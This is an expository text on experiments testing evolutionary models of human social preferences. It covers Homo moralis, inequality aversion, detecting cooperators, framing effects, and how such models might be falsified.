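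The share of people who count as selfish depends on how selfishness is defined. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, analysed an experiment from 2003 with 96 students in Zurich. One player moved first, and the other saw that move before replying. If both cooperated, each earned 30 points, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 5. Each student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move, and estimated how often other students would cooperate in response to cooperation. A die roll then decided who moved first.

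| How students replied | Share of students | Cooperated when moving first |
|---|---|---|
| Always defected | 47% | 29% |
| Copied the first mover | 38% | 92% |
| Always cooperated | 9% | 78% |
| Did the opposite of the first mover | 6% | 17% |

When they moved second, nearly half the students chose as selfish people would. But a selfish person moving first should cooperate if she expects enough others to cooperate in return, and defect otherwise. Only 28 per cent of the students chose in both roles as a selfish person with their beliefs would.

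### Which motives fit best?

Miettinen and colleagues compared selfishness with five other motives. Altruism did badly because it cannot explain the students who copied the first mover. A student who cooperates with a defector gives up 5 points and raises the defector's payoff by 40, while one who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 20 points and raises the cooperator's payoff by 25. Anyone altruistic enough to return cooperation would therefore also cooperate with a defector. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, altruism produces conditional cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas but not in one with these payoffs, yet 38 per cent of the students cooperated conditionally.

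Homo moralis, who gives a weight κ to what she would earn if the other player acted as she does, can behave like these students. Averaged over both roles, two people who cooperate when moving first earn 30 each if they also return cooperation, and 27.5 each if they exploit it. Returning cooperation lowers a person's own earnings by 20 when she moves second, or by 10 averaged over both roles. She therefore returns it if 2.5κ is at least 10(1 − κ), which means κ must be at least 0.8. With a κ that high, she also cooperates when she moves first, whatever she expects in return. Of the 36 conditional cooperators, 33 did so.

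| Motive | Students it can explain | Score for precision | Statistical misfit (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Dislike of inequality | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Concern for the other, stronger when one is ahead | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| The same concern, plus a reaction to the other's conduct | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
| Homo moralis | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

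The precision score is the share of students whose answers a motive explains minus the share of possible answers it allows, since a motive that allows almost any answer can explain many students without predicting much. Homo moralis comes first on this score but fourth on the BIC, which measures how badly a formula fits the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable weight, so lower is better.

Homo moralis fits the students' choices well only if κ can vary widely between them, from 0 for those who always defected to 1 for those who always cooperated. When Miettinen and colleagues estimated a single κ for everyone, the best fit was 0. The Homo moralis theorem predicts a single κ for a whole population, so such a wide spread is hard to reconcile with it unless the students acquired their values in very different settings.

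The students' estimates also test the assumption that people know how others behave. On average they expected 49 per cent of second movers to return cooperation, and 47 per cent did. But conditional cooperators expected 67 per cent to do so, while students who always defected expected 35 per cent. The defectors were pessimistic, like the selfish players in Gamba's centipede game.

### Measuring the moral weight

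A single game can't show whether someone has several motives at once. For *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023), Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore had 136 people in Tilburg play 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Each person chose in both roles and stated what they expected others to do.

Their trust games show how to tell morality from a concern about how money is divided. In one of them, both players get 30 if the first mover does not trust. If she trusts, the second mover can reward her, which gives both 70, or exploit her, which gives him 90 and leaves her 10. If she expects exploitation and cares only about how the money is divided, the size of the reward does not affect her choice, because she does not expect to receive it.

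Now suppose her κ is 0.25 and she would reward trust herself. If both players acted as she does, trusting would earn each of them 70 points instead of 30, and she values this moral gain at 0.25 × 40 = 10. If she trusts someone who will exploit her, she loses 20 points half the time, or 10 on average, which she counts as 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. The gain is larger than the loss, so she trusts. If the reward were 50 instead of 70, the moral gain would be 0.25 × 20 = 5, and she would not trust.

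Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated how much people disliked earning less than the other player, how much they disliked earning more, and how large their κ was. Their main results cover 112 people and leave out 24 whose estimates were implausibly large. They then asked how well one or two typical sets of preferences could describe everybody.

| Assumption about risk | Group | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead | κ |
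|---|---|---|---|---|
| People ignore risk | Everyone | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| | 62% of people | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% of people | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| People dislike risk | Everyone | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| | 59% of people | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| | 41% of people | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.17 |

Every group had a positive κ, and no group was purely selfish. The other estimates are less certain, because a proposer who offers an equal split in the ultimatum game may dislike being ahead or may want to avoid the risk of rejection. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that people dislike risk, the formulas fitted better, κ doubled, and two fifths of the people seemed to enjoy being ahead.

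Including morality in the model also did little to improve predictions. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's preferences from 17 of the games and used them to predict that person's choices in the remaining one.

| Motives in the formula | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 20.8% |
| Selfishness | 48.8% |
| Dislike of being behind or ahead | 55.2% |
| The same, plus morality | 55.5% |
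| The same, plus reciprocity | 59.1% |
| The same, plus both | 58.8% |

Reciprocity helped more, but its estimates were odd. One group, about two fifths of the people, seemed less bothered by being ahead when the other player had been kind to them. When each person was considered separately, the best formula by the BIC included κ for only 21 of the 112 people and was pure selfishness for another 21. But a weak motive is hard to detect from only 18 games per person.

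Van Leeuwen and Alger see their results as agreeing with the model of small groups that exchange members, in which selection favours self-interest and morality together with either altruism or spite towards others' material payoffs. The agreement is loose, because the larger group in the main estimates has both attitudes. People in this group dislike inequality, so they are altruistic towards those who have less than they do and spiteful towards those who have more.

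### Can strangers read each other's preferences?

The commitment effect requires people to recognise each other's preferences, at least some of the time. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports that the 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. They predicted one another's choices better than chance.

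Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments. In two of them, but not the third, people showed some ability to predict whether their partner would cooperate. When the researchers combined these with the 1993 experiment and two other studies, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected, with a margin of error from 1.34 to 3.57. For example, if people expected cooperation from 60 per cent of defectors, they would expect it from about 77 per cent of cooperators.

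That is too little to protect guilt in the trust game with noisy signs. Guilt spreads there only if guilt-prone people look honest more than twice as often as exploiters. At the accuracy Sparks and colleagues found, that would require fewer than about 8 per cent of exploiters to look honest, but people in the experiments tended to expect too much cooperation. Faint signs are more useful where people can adjust their effort by small amounts. In the effort model, selection favoured slight altruism even if people knew each other's preferences in only a tenth of their meetings.

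Strangers who talk without knowing that a game is coming may learn nothing about each other's intentions. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes before learning that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. They guessed each other's choices correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108. Their guesses matched their own choices 87 per cent of the time, so they seem to have assumed that others would choose as they did.

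Another result fits the objection that exploiters will mimic trustworthy people. After controlling for students' own choices, Manson and colleagues found that students expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, such as manipulating others. But these people were less likely to cooperate with someone who had often interrupted them.

The experiments may have had different results because people talked about different things. In the 1993 experiment they could discuss the game and make promises, so a listener could judge whether a promise was sincere. Knowing each other better might also help, but the evidence is limited. The few acquainted pairs in one of the earlier studies predicted each other perfectly, while those in Sparks and colleagues' first experiment did no better than chance. In all these experiments, people predicted one choice,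 which is easier than learning someone's preferences well enough to know what she would do in any game.

### When the description changes the choice

In an experiment by John List that Capraro and colleagues describe, dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and dictators could give away up to $5. About 70 per cent gave something, and the most common gift was $2.50. List then let other dictators either give money or take $1 from the recipient. Only 20 per cent took the dollar, but the most common choice was now to give nothing. Someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing, and who cares only about the resulting amounts of money, should still prefer it when taking $1 is also an option.

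Words can have similar effects. More people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when experimenters called it the "community game" than when they called it the "Wall Street game". More responders turned down offers in an ultimatum game when the instructions described this as rejecting the proposer's offer than when they described it as reducing the proposer's payoff. Some experimenters also found that dictators were more generous when the instructions presented the choice as taking from the recipient instead of giving, but others found no difference.

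Capraro and colleagues argue that no utility function based only on the players and their monetary payoffs can explain all these results. Homo moralis has such a utility function, since the payoff she imagines is also an amount of money, and renaming the game does not change it. A defender could reply that a player might expect more cooperation from others in a "community game", but this does not work for the dictator game, in which the recipient makes no choice.

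Honesty raises a related problem. In one common experiment, people roll a die that nobody else can see and are paid according to the number they report. No other player's choice affects the payment, so Homo moralis would report the highest-paying number, as a selfish person would, whatever her κ. Yet many people report honestly even when lying would earn them more. A taste for telling the truth itself, like the one in Mohlin and Rigos's model, can explain this.

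These results count against particular preferences, not the indirect evolutionary approach as a whole. A subjective payoff can depend on anything, including whether an act has a name that people associate with wrongdoing. In several of the experiments, the wording affected choices by changing what people thought was morally right or socially appropriate. A modeller could include a taste for doing what one's community calls right among the tastes that compete. She would then have to specify what people gain materially by paying attention to the wording, which models that include only actions and payoffs leave out.

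### Did selection produce these preferences?

None of the experiments measured whether people with one preference left more children or imitators than people with another. Researchers usually argue for selection indirectly, by noting that a preference that would have done well in the past is common now. Koliofotis (2020), in *Applying evolutionary methods in economics*, examines a version of this argument by the economist Terence Burnham, who proposed inferring people's preferences from the behaviour that would have been adaptive for our ancestors.

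Koliofotis objects that many different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Selection in repeated games may favour Tit-for-Tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A person might follow this rule because she calculates that it benefits her, cares about her partner, enjoys giving or likes fair outcomes. A model of how behaviour evolves gives no reason to think she has one of these motives rather than another.

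He recommends the indirect evolutionary approach as a remedy, because its models include preferences explicitly and eliminate some of them, leaving fewer hypotheses to test in the laboratory. The models can also suggest preferences that nobody had thought to test. Homo moralis, for example, came out of a theorem, which later led van Leeuwen and Alger to look for it in Tilburg.

However, how many preferences the models rule out depends on their assumptions. If preferences are hidden, selection cannot favour one motive over another when both lead to the same behaviour, and if preferences are visible and depend on the partner's type, almost any outcome can be stable. Koliofotis's objection to models of behaviour therefore also applies to some models of preferences.

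He also criticises the indirect models for ignoring history. Their results follow from assumed conditions, and modellers rarely check whether people ever lived under those conditions. He contrasts this with the work of Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who looked for evidence about violence between groups and the size of hunter-gatherer bands. They concluded that bands had around 90 members, too many for simple reciprocity between pairs to explain human cooperation.

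Group size can make a large difference to what a model predicts. In Huck and Oechssler's model, for example, a taste for rejecting unfair offers spreads only in small groups. In a band of 90 in which everybody dealt with everybody else, it would spread only if unfair offers were below about 1 per cent of the sum being divided. The model could still explain why people reject larger offers if members of the band dealt mainly with a few others, but this would need evidence.

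Another explanation is that people cooperate in one-off encounters out of habits that were adaptive in repeated ones. Burnham and others suggest that our ancestors lived in small groups where they met the same people repeatedly and had reputations to protect. People may now cooperate with strangers in a laboratory because their minds treat every encounter as if it could have consequences. Koliofotis reports mixed evidence for this, since pictures of watching eyes made people more cooperative in some experiments and had no effect in others. If this explanation is right, generosity in one-off experiments does not support models in which unselfish preferences succeed among strangers who meet once.

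### What could prove a model wrong?

An experiment cannot refute a theorem, only show that a population does not behave as it would if it had met the theorem's conditions. For most populations, nobody knows whether those conditions held. The Homo moralis theorem makes κ equal to the index of assortativity, σ, but nobody has measured σ for the ancestors of the people in Tilburg, or for the parents and teachers from whom they learned their values. An estimated κ of 0.10 is compatible with the theorem if σ was also 0.10, and an estimate of 0.40 would have been if σ was 0.40.

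Comparing populations would be a real test because the prediction could fail. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest that differences in migration and in conflict between groups should lead to different preferences. In the earlier example of two-man hunting teams, σ is 0.64 if a fifth of young men leave their native village, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if half of them leave. If a study of many villages found that κ was no higher where fewer men left, that would count against the theorem as an account of those villages.

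A test of the models' predictions would need data on recent migration if people learn their values from others, and on migration over many generations if they inherit them genetically. Researchers would also have to separate morality from altruism and spite, because the same migration affects those too through competition between neighbours. The estimates from Tilburg show that this separation depends on what researchers assume about risk.

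A second kind of test would check whether relatives' concern for each other depends on how they make a living. The models predict that it does, as in Alger's comparison of whale hunters and farmers, only if preferences are visible rather than hidden. If equally related people were more generous to each other where their work required teamwork, that would favour the models with visible preferences, whereas generosity that did not vary with work would count against them.

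Even then, a modeller could respond to a failed prediction by changing the game, the visibility of preferences or the set of possible mutants, since each can reverse a result. A test is therefore only informative if researchers fix those choices before they see the data. Van Leeuwen and Alger did part of this by registering their games, sample size and main estimates in advance. To test an evolutionary explanation, they would also have had to register σ and the values of κ that would count against the theory.
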